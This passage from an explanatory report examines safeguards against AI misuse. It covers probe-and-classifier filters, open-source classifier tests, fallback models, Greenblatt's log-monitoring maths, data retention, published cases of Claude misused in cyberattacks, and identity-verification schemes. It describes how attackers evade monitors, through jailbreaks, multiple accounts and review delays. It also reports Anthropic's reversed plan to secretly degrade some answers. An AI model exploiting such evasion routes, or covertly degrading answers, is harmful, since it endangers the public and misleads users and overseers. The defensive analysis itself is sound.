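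Training a probe is also difficult because each example carries one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same polite paragraph. Ordinary training would lead the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% dangerous, since half the examples that contain it are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. The opening then counts for very little because its score is low. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm would cut off the rest of the answer. The averaging and the weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best.

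A probe takes almost no computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, their best probe did nearly as well as the large classifier from the cascade, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

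Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone. Their rankings of the recorded attacks were less similar than those of two external classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests this is partly because attackers have much less control over a model's internal activations than over the words of a request.

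In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest current model at the time. The system then averages the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. Because the probe needs almost no extra compute, the compute required for filtering drops from 0.433 to about 0.055 in the units used above, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that filtering adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

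Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

| System | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
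|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, and the gain in security is likely but less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities, which isn't far above the one that was found. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half the questions and raised the prizes between rounds. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in false alarms, measured from the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The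 final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The 0.05% is also an average over all Claude users, most of whom never mention a pathogen. A virologist will set off the filter far more often than a novelist.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google also uses probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity than in weapons chemistry because harmful requests look like defensive security work and even everyday programming. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested many probe designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only what users send and not the model's answers.

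Simple probes did badly on long inputs. Gemini accepts around a million tokens at once, enough for several complete software projects, and a probe that averages its score over all of them will lose a dangerous passage among the harmless code. The opposite approach, taking the highest score at any single point, catches the passage but also fires on harmless code, since a million tokens offer a million chances for a false alarm. One probe of that kind flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. They compared it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to act as a classifier:

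| | Simple averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

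The chosen probe performs about as well as the full language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's in that the probe classifies the clear cases in both directions, and only the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, go to the language model. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error overlap.

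To set a filter's thresholds, every operator also has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack, and as 25 times worse than a false alarm on a harmless security question. That weighting makes sense for a company with many customers and very few attackers, but it means their best-scoring probe can flag many harmless questions from security students. An operator more concerned about missed attacks could choose another probe from the same family. The probe with the fewest misses let through only 0.8% of the known jailbreaks, but flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

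Google and Anthropic measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, even though Google's look much worse. Kramár and colleagues count every harmful prompt that the probe fails to flag, whether or not Gemini would have answered it, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count only methods that extracted detailed answers to most of a list of questions. The two papers also cover different subjects. Still, the last row of the table is a reason to worry about disguised requests, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since deployed probes of this kind.

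### Filters that anyone can download

A company without Anthropic's or Google's resources can download one of several ready-made classifiers. In August 2026 LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested six of them. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* used 33 tasks with a concealed threat, such as a disguised pathogen genome, and 40 tasks from routine research. The requests included the data files.

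Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the legitimate work. Flagging 55% of all tasks at random would have caught 55% of the threats, so Llama Guard 4 did only 21 percentage points better than chance. Nvidia's Nemotron let most of the routine research through but caught only 9% of the threats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given written instructions about biological weapons, flagged 24% of the threats and 28% of the routine tasks, slightly worse than chance.

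Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral had released a few days earlier, lets the operator choose the threshold. Moving the threshold helps only if dangerous requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but in LatchBio's test Shieldstral scored a random threat above a random routine task only 41% of the time. It gave its highest danger score to a routine toolkit for engineering *Salmonella*.

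The classifiers seemed to react more to alarming names and unfamiliar file formats than to the science. Five of the six refused a project to control malaria through mosquito genetics, and one of them labelled it as sexual content. Llama Guard's category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and 3 times on actual threats.

The test was hard. Developers trained most of these classifiers to catch general abuse and never claimed that they could find a pathogen hidden in a file of genetic code. The sample was also small, at 73 tasks. Still, the results show that Anthropic's classifiers succeed because of the rules and examples behind them, and that a company can't get the same protection by adding just any classifier to its product. In an earlier study, LatchBio found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine biology more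 often than disguised threats, although an outsider couldn't tell whether the model or a filter had refused.

### The safety margin and the fallback

An operator who can't cleanly separate harmful from harmless requests can choose whether to block too many or too few. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones score above 70, and a certain jailbreak lowers any score by 20 (these numbers are invented). With the threshold at 70, a dangerous request that should score 80 scores 60 and gets through. With the threshold at 40, the system still blocks it, and the jailbreak only unlocks harmless requests that would have scored between 40 and 60.

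The margin also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and at its launch in June 2026 the filters caught almost every question about biology. The company reasoned that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, even from people with no interest in biology. The August update narrowed the margin and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. A wide margin protects well against jailbreaks that shift the score a little, but much less against a universal jailbreak, which can move a request's score across the entire margin.

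Anthropic can set a wide margin partly because the system usually sends a request blocked on Fable 5 to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, though that figure again includes everyone who never asks about biology or security. Most people who do ask lose much less by getting a good answer from an older model than by getting no answer. The switch can still be a serious loss for a specialist who chose Fable 5 because the older model wasn't good enough, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

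Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement for Fable 5.2, the latest version. Flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Companies that use the model through its API have to set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise, they receive only a message that the request was blocked. Opus has its own filters, which may also block the request. These filters are necessary because the fallback gives answers to users whose requests a classifier has just flagged as suspicious.

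The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and attached files, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those in biology. The charge is meant to make it expensive to test the filters with thousands of variations, but researchers blocked by mistake also pay it.

### Interventions the user cannot see

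Telling users when the filter acts on a request helps honest users, who can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. It also helps attackers by showing them which attempts failed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tried filtering without notice in one area, requests for help with building advanced AI models. These requests lie outside biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but a developer could apply the same method to any subject.

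The software developer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage, from the model's 319-page safety document, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). According to the text he quotes, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, without telling the user or handing the requests to another model. It would do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it wrote, or using a slightly retrained version. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

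AI researchers objected strongly. According to Fortune (2026), their basic complaint was that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Others opposed the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that to slow AI development, the leading laboratory should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

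Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. Its explanation, which Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), contains the best argument for hidden safeguards. Users can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. Attackers don't know where a hidden filter's edges are, so it can cover a much narrower set of requests and therefore produces few false alarms. Anthropic chose the hidden version because it wanted to release the model quickly, a decision it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

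The argument about probing has some merit. Anthropic thought that instant feedback had helped the participants in its 2025 demonstration. An attacker who receives a subtly useless protocol may lose months before discovering the problem, whereas one who receives a refusal can try again within a minute. But most flagged requests are likely to be harmless, so most of the spoiled answers would go to people doing legitimate work. A vaccine researcher can work around a refusal, but could take a secretly degraded protocol into the laboratory with no reason to doubt it. Researchers who didn't know about the error also couldn't report it, so the developer would lose the complaints it needs to correct the filter.

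Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development, citing national security among its reasons, but made the restriction visible. Flagged AI development requests now fall back to Opus 5 with the same notice as flagged biology requests, and companies using the API receive a reason for each refusal.

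## The case for logging and reviewing what users ask

An attacker blocked by a visible filter can try again a minute later. If the provider also logs requests, every attempt carries a risk, whether or not it succeeds, because a reviewer may see it and close the account. The provider can then miss most of an attacker's requests and still stop the attack, as long as the attacker has to send many of them.

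Ryan Greenblatt built a full scheme on this idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and he assumed that attackers could jailbreak such models into doing almost anything. Ten years of research on resisting these attacks had made only slow progress, so he asked what a company could do if its next, more dangerous model were just as easy to jailbreak.

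### A monitor that misses nineteen queries in twenty

For biology, the provider would first remove the riskiest material, such as virology, from the training data of its general model. It would then train a second model with that material included, and sell access at perhaps five times the usual price to users whose passports it had checked. The provider would also train the second model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt doesn't consider that step very important. The scheme relies mainly on what happens after the user sends a query.

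Automated monitors score each query and answer for signs of bioterrorism or attempted jailbreaking. Biologists then read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 1% of the total, along with a few chosen at random. If they find evidence of either, the provider bans the user permanently and considers suing. It also refers suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

The monitors differ by design. Some use a weaker model than the one they monitor, and others use an equally capable one. One might receive only the question, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase or a copy with random parts removed. A monitor that receives less text is ordinarily less accurate, but a jailbreak tuned to the complete text may fail when part of it is missing. Attackers would also find it hard to practise, since practising is itself grounds for a ban.

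The case for the scheme rests on a short calculation. If the monitors and reviewers together catch each harmful query with probability *p*, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that *n* queries all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catch is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Greenblatt supposes that the provider can afford to have people read the 0.1% of queries its system flags, and that the system flags only 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful queries. The chance of catching at least one is then 40% if the attacker sends ten harmful queries and 99.4% if they send 100.

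A system that catches only 5% of dangerous requests can still be useful for banning users, because one catch is enough for a ban. It would be useless as a filter, which has to succeed on every request.

Reviewing queries is the expensive part. Suppose, using invented figures, that the biology service receives a million queries a day, 100 of them from one attacker. Reviewers read about 1,000 of the million, including five from the attacker, and spend ten minutes on each. That would take 167 hours of expert work a day, or about 21 full-time people, which a specialised service could pay for. A chatbot with a billion queries a day would need about 21,000 reviewers at the same rate, which is a good reason to put biology in a separate service.

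Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when 199 of every 200 queries they see are innocent. If they recognised only half of the attacker's queries that reached them, *p* would fall to 2.5% and the chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries to 92%.

Even a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if many people try. With 200 independent attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one completes all 100 queries. Greenblatt proposes fixing a rule in advance. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the model, the provider must either make its monitoring much more reliable or shut the biology service down. The provider would catch about 199 of the 200 attackers, which would give it plenty of warning unless they all started in the same week.

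### Skilled attackers and multiple accounts

The formula assumes that every query has the same, independent chance of being caught. Real attackers differ in skill, and a jailbreak that evades the monitors once may evade them every time. If half of all attackers have a method that is never caught, and the other half have a 10% chance of being caught on each query, the average is still 5% per query.

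| Harmful queries sent | Chance of a catch if all attackers face 5% per query | Chance of a catch if half face 0% and half face 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

A provider that tested its monitors on single queries would measure a 5% detection rate in both cases, so it couldn't tell the two systems apart. After 100 queries, one system would have caught almost every attacker and the other only half. The attackers the second system missed would stay undetected even if they sent more queries. They would probably also be the most capable, so the 50% figure may overstate how well that system works.

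Greenblatt's varied monitors are meant to make total immunity rare, and he also proposes a test that would reveal it. The provider would ask a red team, including experts in both biology and language models, to attack its system. The scheme passes only if the team very probably gets caught before completing about 50 varied harmful queries. The test measures the outcome of a whole attack, so it doesn't assume that detections are independent. A team would get caught about 92% of the time in the first column of the table and about 50% in the second. If four separate teams all got caught, the second case would be hard to believe, since that would happen only about 6% of the time.

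An attacker can also open more than one account. Suppose the provider bans an account at its first catch, but the answer to that last query has already gone out. An account that tries to send *m* harmful queries then receives, on average:

answers = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ) / *p*

With *p* at 5%, an attacker who tries to send 100 queries from one account gets about 20 answers before the ban. If the attacker spreads the same queries evenly over 20 accounts that the provider can't link, each account receives about 4.5 answers, for a total of about 90. The provider still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one query, and will typically ban four or five accounts.

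The value of a catch therefore depends heavily on what the provider does next. If investigators can connect the banned account to the other 19, for instance by a shared payment card, the provider can close them all. Greenblatt would also consider temporary bans for people closely associated with a banned user. His passport checks serve the same purpose, since they make a second account hard to get. Without some such link, the 99.4% is mostly the chance of inconveniencing an attacker who can keep using the other accounts.

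Delay causes a similar problem. The calculation assumes that the ban takes effect before the next query, but a human review may take hours or days, and a user could send all 100 queries in an afternoon. Greenblatt suggests suspending users who have many queries waiting for review. The provider could also refuse suspicious queries, or send them to a weaker model, at a much lower threshold than it uses for human review. It might block the most suspicious 2% of queries and have people review only the top 0.2%. He concedes that blocking gives attackers feedback, so the provider would have to look for people exploiting it.

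### Biology and cybercrime

The number of answers an attacker needs differs greatly between biology and cybercrime. For biology, Greenblatt and OpenAI both expect that amateurs would need extended help. Greenblatt, who notes that he isn't a biosecurity expert, assumes this would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. Since a few hundred answers could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the provider has to catch almost everyone who tries.

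Cybercrime already employs thousands or tens of thousands of people. Unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, so the damage grows with the volume of use. Greenblatt suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require limiting cybercrime queries to fewer than about 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per query. Society can absorb many losses of that size, whereas missing one would-be bioterrorist could be far worse than missing a hundred hackers.

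This tolerance is useful because hacking skills are too close to ordinary programming for a provider to move them into a separate service, as it could with virology. The monitoring therefore has to cover the main model, so it must be cheap to run. Weak monitors would check all inputs, more expensive ones would check suspicious inputs and a random sample, and people would read perhaps 0.01%. Bans would be less effective without identity checks. The provider would use its estimate of criminal use to estimate the total damage, and would introduce identity checks if that damage passed a set level.

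Queries are a less useful unit of measurement with newer models, because a hacker can now give an AI agent one instruction and leave it to work through hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. Longer chains of action give a monitor more chances to catch an attack. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of flagging each step would flag a 500-step attack 99.3% of the time. But the agent might finish all 500 steps before a reviewer looked at the first flag.

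Detecting misuse a few days late is less of a problem in biology than in data theft. Someone who has obtained a protocol still has to buy materials and make the experiments work, so late detection could still prevent the harm. Banning a user two days after they stole a company's customer records helps the company much less. Log review may therefore suit biology better than the field's low tolerance for missed cases suggests, provided that someone takes action outside the platform.

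Greenblatt's biology argument fails if a few answers are enough. In a footnote, he considers a model that occasionally supplies a brilliant idea or points to the right source, so that between one and 30 queries would be dangerous. If each query had a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching the user would be 79% over 30 queries but only 5% for one, and the user might already have read the answer by then. He thinks this kind of help probably wouldn't contribute much to bioterrorism, but says the question could be a crux.

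When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended its biology filters well beyond the narrow set of weapons questions it used to block. It said it was concerned about well-resourced attackers doing high-risk research, and that models had become better at completing real scientific tasks. An expert with a laboratory may need far fewer answers than Greenblatt's struggling amateurs, so a provider worried about such experts needs a filter that works the first time.

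### Why Anthropic keeps the logs for 30 days

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models is the clearest example of a provider acting on this reasoning. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and affected only business customers with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works, and an espionage or extortion campaign may show up only when a classifier examines a long run of traffic. The company also uses the logs to find and reduce false alarms, and says it won't train models on them.

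Anthropic doesn't expect its filters to hold against everyone. When it launched Fable 5, it said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and ...". This is close to Greenblatt's position, except that Anthropic also relies on strong filters. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten leading filters. The institute ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans, and said that the flags it repeatedly triggered would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

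A provider can spot accounts that repeatedly trigger alerts without storing anyone's prompts. AWS, for example, used classifier results to identify recurring behaviour on Bedrock even when the service kept no prompts or answers. Stored text matters more for catching attackers whose requests look harmless one at a time. It also lets a person judge whether a flagged user is a criminal or a microbiologist doing legitimate work.

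That makes the need to keep everything for 30 days less obvious than the need to keep some record. OpenAI has a narrower option for business customers whose content it doesn't normally keep. It can start retaining a customer's content on particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may keep only what its classifiers flag, which its staff may then read, and it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This exposes much less innocent work than keeping everything, but OpenAI can't use it to recover the earlier steps of an attack that nobody suspected at the time.

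In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that its retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but says the rule allows it to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

### Who holds the log and who reads it

The record an investigator can use depends on where the customer bought the model. This table compares default terms from late 2026 and leaves out the exemptions that some business customers have. It uses Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, AWS's *Data retention*, and the published rules of Google Cloud and OpenAI.

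| Service | Content stored | Time stored | Who holds or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable models bought from Anthropic | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable models on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models through its API | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | OpenAI |
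| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Prompts under investigation after a classifier alert | Up to 90 days | Google |

To use Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock customers must let AWS review their content, while Google Cloud customers must agree to share theirs with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic runs the model itself and is the data processor.

An attacker who split a project between Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's Bedrock would leave half the evidence with each company. Each could search its half for patterns, but they would have to share their findings to see the whole attack. The 20-account calculation applies here too, and the attacker wouldn't need false names.

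The 30-day limit also makes long projects harder to trace. A stolen password may be useful for only a few days, but a weapons project could take many months, in which case the harmless-looking early questions would be deleted before the alarming later ones arrived. Providers usually keep flagged material longer. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. So after a month, the provider mostly has a record of what already looked suspicious.

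People read only a small part of what providers store. By default, no Anthropic employee can open a retained business conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Google Cloud says that, for ordinary Google models, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation, and that continued problems can lead to suspension. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. According to Microsoft Tech Community, Microsoft captures only a sample of the flagged material from OpenAI models on its cloud for possible review.

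These practices depend more on automated flags than Greenblatt's scheme does. He suggests that reviewers also read some queries at random, and perhaps a few from every user. This would help them estimate how many attacks the monitors miss, because reviewers who see only flagged queries can count false alarms but not missed attacks. Random reading is unlikely to catch a particular attacker, however. If reviewers read 0.1% of queries, they would have a less than 10% chance of seeing any from an attacker who sent 100.

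Large companies are taking over some of this review under a customer-controlled arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic still thinks human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own employees to do it. A customer's staff are well placed to notice when a request from their account didn't come from an employee, though they are a much weaker check if the company itself is misusing the model.

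### What the logs have exposed

Anthropic has published cases of misuse since its 2025 report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators get leads from the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. They review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share it with governments and other companies. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI, which also combines automated checks with human reviewers, has disrupted more than 40 networks.

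The September 2026 collection covers seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. Several of the cyber cases show how much an attacker can do before being banned.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage of its operations. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a North African government's technology authority. It also copied mail records from at least eight organisations and exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

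Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One operator used ten rented cloud machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They broke into one software company and through it reached the data of about 200 of its customers.

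The attackers also worked fast. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, they collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If a reviewer checked flags once every morning, two of these attacks could have started and finished between checks.

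Anthropic's investigators could still use the logs to reconstruct whom the attackers had targeted and what software they had used, and the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners. If the model had simply refused the first request, there would have been no list of victims. This information helps the next potential victim, but it does little for the 300,000 people whose identity records the espionage group already had. Losses like theirs are also hard to express in dollars, which makes Greenblatt's damage limit for cybercrime difficult to apply.

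The cases can't show how many attackers the logs miss, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel of those it had found. A larger study has the same limitation. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It selected those accounts from all the bans because it had enough detail to analyse them. Neither collection gives an estimate of *p*, the number that Greenblatt's argument depends on.

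Only one case in the September collection involved Fable or Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months when the period covered by the collection ended, and a careful attacker might not have appeared in the logs yet.

In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue their attack on a nonprofit. During that time, their requests carried the account name of the company whose key they had stolen.

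## The case for checking who the user is

A provider can read every question an account sends without knowing who is asking, even if the account's key hasn't been stolen. Advocates of identity checks want the provider to establish who a user is before giving them access to a dangerous capability.

Their best argument concerns requests like the hospital engineer's, which can be research or preparation for an attack depending on who sends them. The engineer has the hospital's permission, and an attacker doesn't. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse includes dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". An attacker can claim that the owner agreed, but a provider that has confirmed the engineer's employer has some evidence beyond the user's word, and it can help the engineer without helping everyone who copies the request.

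Checking users' identities also makes a ban harder to evade, as in Greenblatt's scheme, and prosecutors need to know whom to charge. If a provider reports an anonymous account to the police, officers have to try to identify the user from payment records and internet addresses, and they may fail.

Checking a user's passport makes lying riskier, because if the engineer's story turns out to be false, the provider knows whom to ban and the police know whom to arrest. The check doesn't reveal what the user intends, so the case for identity checks depends on how hard they are to cheat and on how much the people who pass them fear being caught.

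### Vouching, screening and monitoring

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026) sets out a scheme of this kind for biological design tools, not chatbots. These tools are specialised models that predict the structure of proteins or generate new proteins and genomes. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the sequences they produce whether the result would be toxic or cause disease. Software can compare a sequence with known pathogens, but a new design may resemble none of them. The host of such a tool often can't tell whether an output is dangerous, let alone why the user wants it, so the paper proposes judging the user instead.

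The scheme has three tiers:

- Institutional vouching: a researcher applies through a university, hospital, government laboratory or company, which confirms the person's identity, role and proposed use. The host decides which institutions to trust, and demands more of them for riskier tools. It refuses anyone on US sanctions or terrorism lists, or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
- Output screening: the host compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. It can freeze a suspicious output while a person checks it against the purpose the user declared.
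- Behavioural monitoring: the host adds up warning signs over time, such as repeated flags or unusual patterns of access. A person decides whether to suspend the user.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two users who generate sequences resembling viral proteins. One is a researcher developing influenza vaccines. The screen flags the sequences, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared project, and the work continues. The other user claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes (the small set of genes in a cell's energy-producing structures). That project doesn't require such sequences, so the reviewer escalates the case.

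A user's declared purpose can make it much easier to judge whether a flagged user is an attacker, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the tool has 1,000 honest vaccine researchers, of whom 900 generate influenza-like sequences in their normal work, and 1,000 honest mitochondrial researchers, of whom two do so by accident. If each group also contains one attacker who generates such sequences, a user flagged for them has a 1 in 901 chance of being the attacker among the vaccine researchers and a 1 in 3 chance among the mitochondrial researchers.

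An attacker can do the same calculation and declare a vaccine project. The comparison then catches only people who are careless or who change their plans after approval. Against a careful attacker, the scheme depends mostly on whether the institution has checked that the applicant works on vaccines.

Vouching also does little to stop a real vaccine researcher who decides to cause harm. Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse by someone with a genuine affiliation is hard to detect, and that no system of access control fully solves the problem. The FBI concluded, for example, that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, though he died before any trial. A defender of vouching can reply that few people hold such credentials, and that investigators have a much shorter list of suspects if every user is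 known by name. Being identifiable helps to deter people who want to escape punishment, but not those who don't expect to survive.

The scheme also works only if the tools stay on a provider's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so people can use them without applying for access.

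Chatbots would need a different arrangement, because a university can't vouch for everyone with a question about viruses. Feldman and colleagues accept tight restrictions partly because few people without a laboratory have any reason to design a virus, and they acknowledge that general-purpose language models have a much wider range of users. A chatbot provider can still keep ordinary safeguards for most people and verify only the small group who ask for more access.

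### The comparison with banks

Feldman and colleagues based their model on the rules against money laundering. Banks verify their customers, check them against sanctions lists, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The paper makes a reasonable case that people tolerate these checks, since payment systems still handle enormous volumes. It offers much less evidence that the checks catch criminals. For that, it cites guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets the standards, rather than measured results.

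Measurements of how well financial checks work are discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. The experiment tested company-formation firms more than banks, but it is relevant because Feldman and colleagues admit that a government could create a front institution to vouch for its own people. Finance does have ways to detect actors who hide behind complicated ownership, as they suggest, but these methods often fail.

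The amount of money seized is an incomplete measure, because it leaves out criminals who never tried and cases that police solved later with a bank's records. A tool for designing genomes should also be easier to guard than a bank. It might have a few thousand users, many of whom publish under their own names, while a bank has to find criminals among millions of customers whose payments look much the same.

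The law, however, requires banks to make these checks, and banks have established channels for sharing suspicions with each other and with the authorities. Feldman and colleagues propose that AI hosts set up a shared exclusion list, so that a user banned by one couldn't move to another, but hosts would join voluntarily. Stopping a small share of money laundering may still be worthwhile, while a single missed attempt to build a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. The banks' record supports using identity checks to deter misuse and help investigators, but gives little reason to expect them to keep out a determined attacker.

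### What verified users can get

The largest working programmes are in cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* recounts, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. It now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. Both companies also have smaller programmes for biology. These are the terms as of late 2026, except that OpenAI's biology terms date from June:

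| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What remains |
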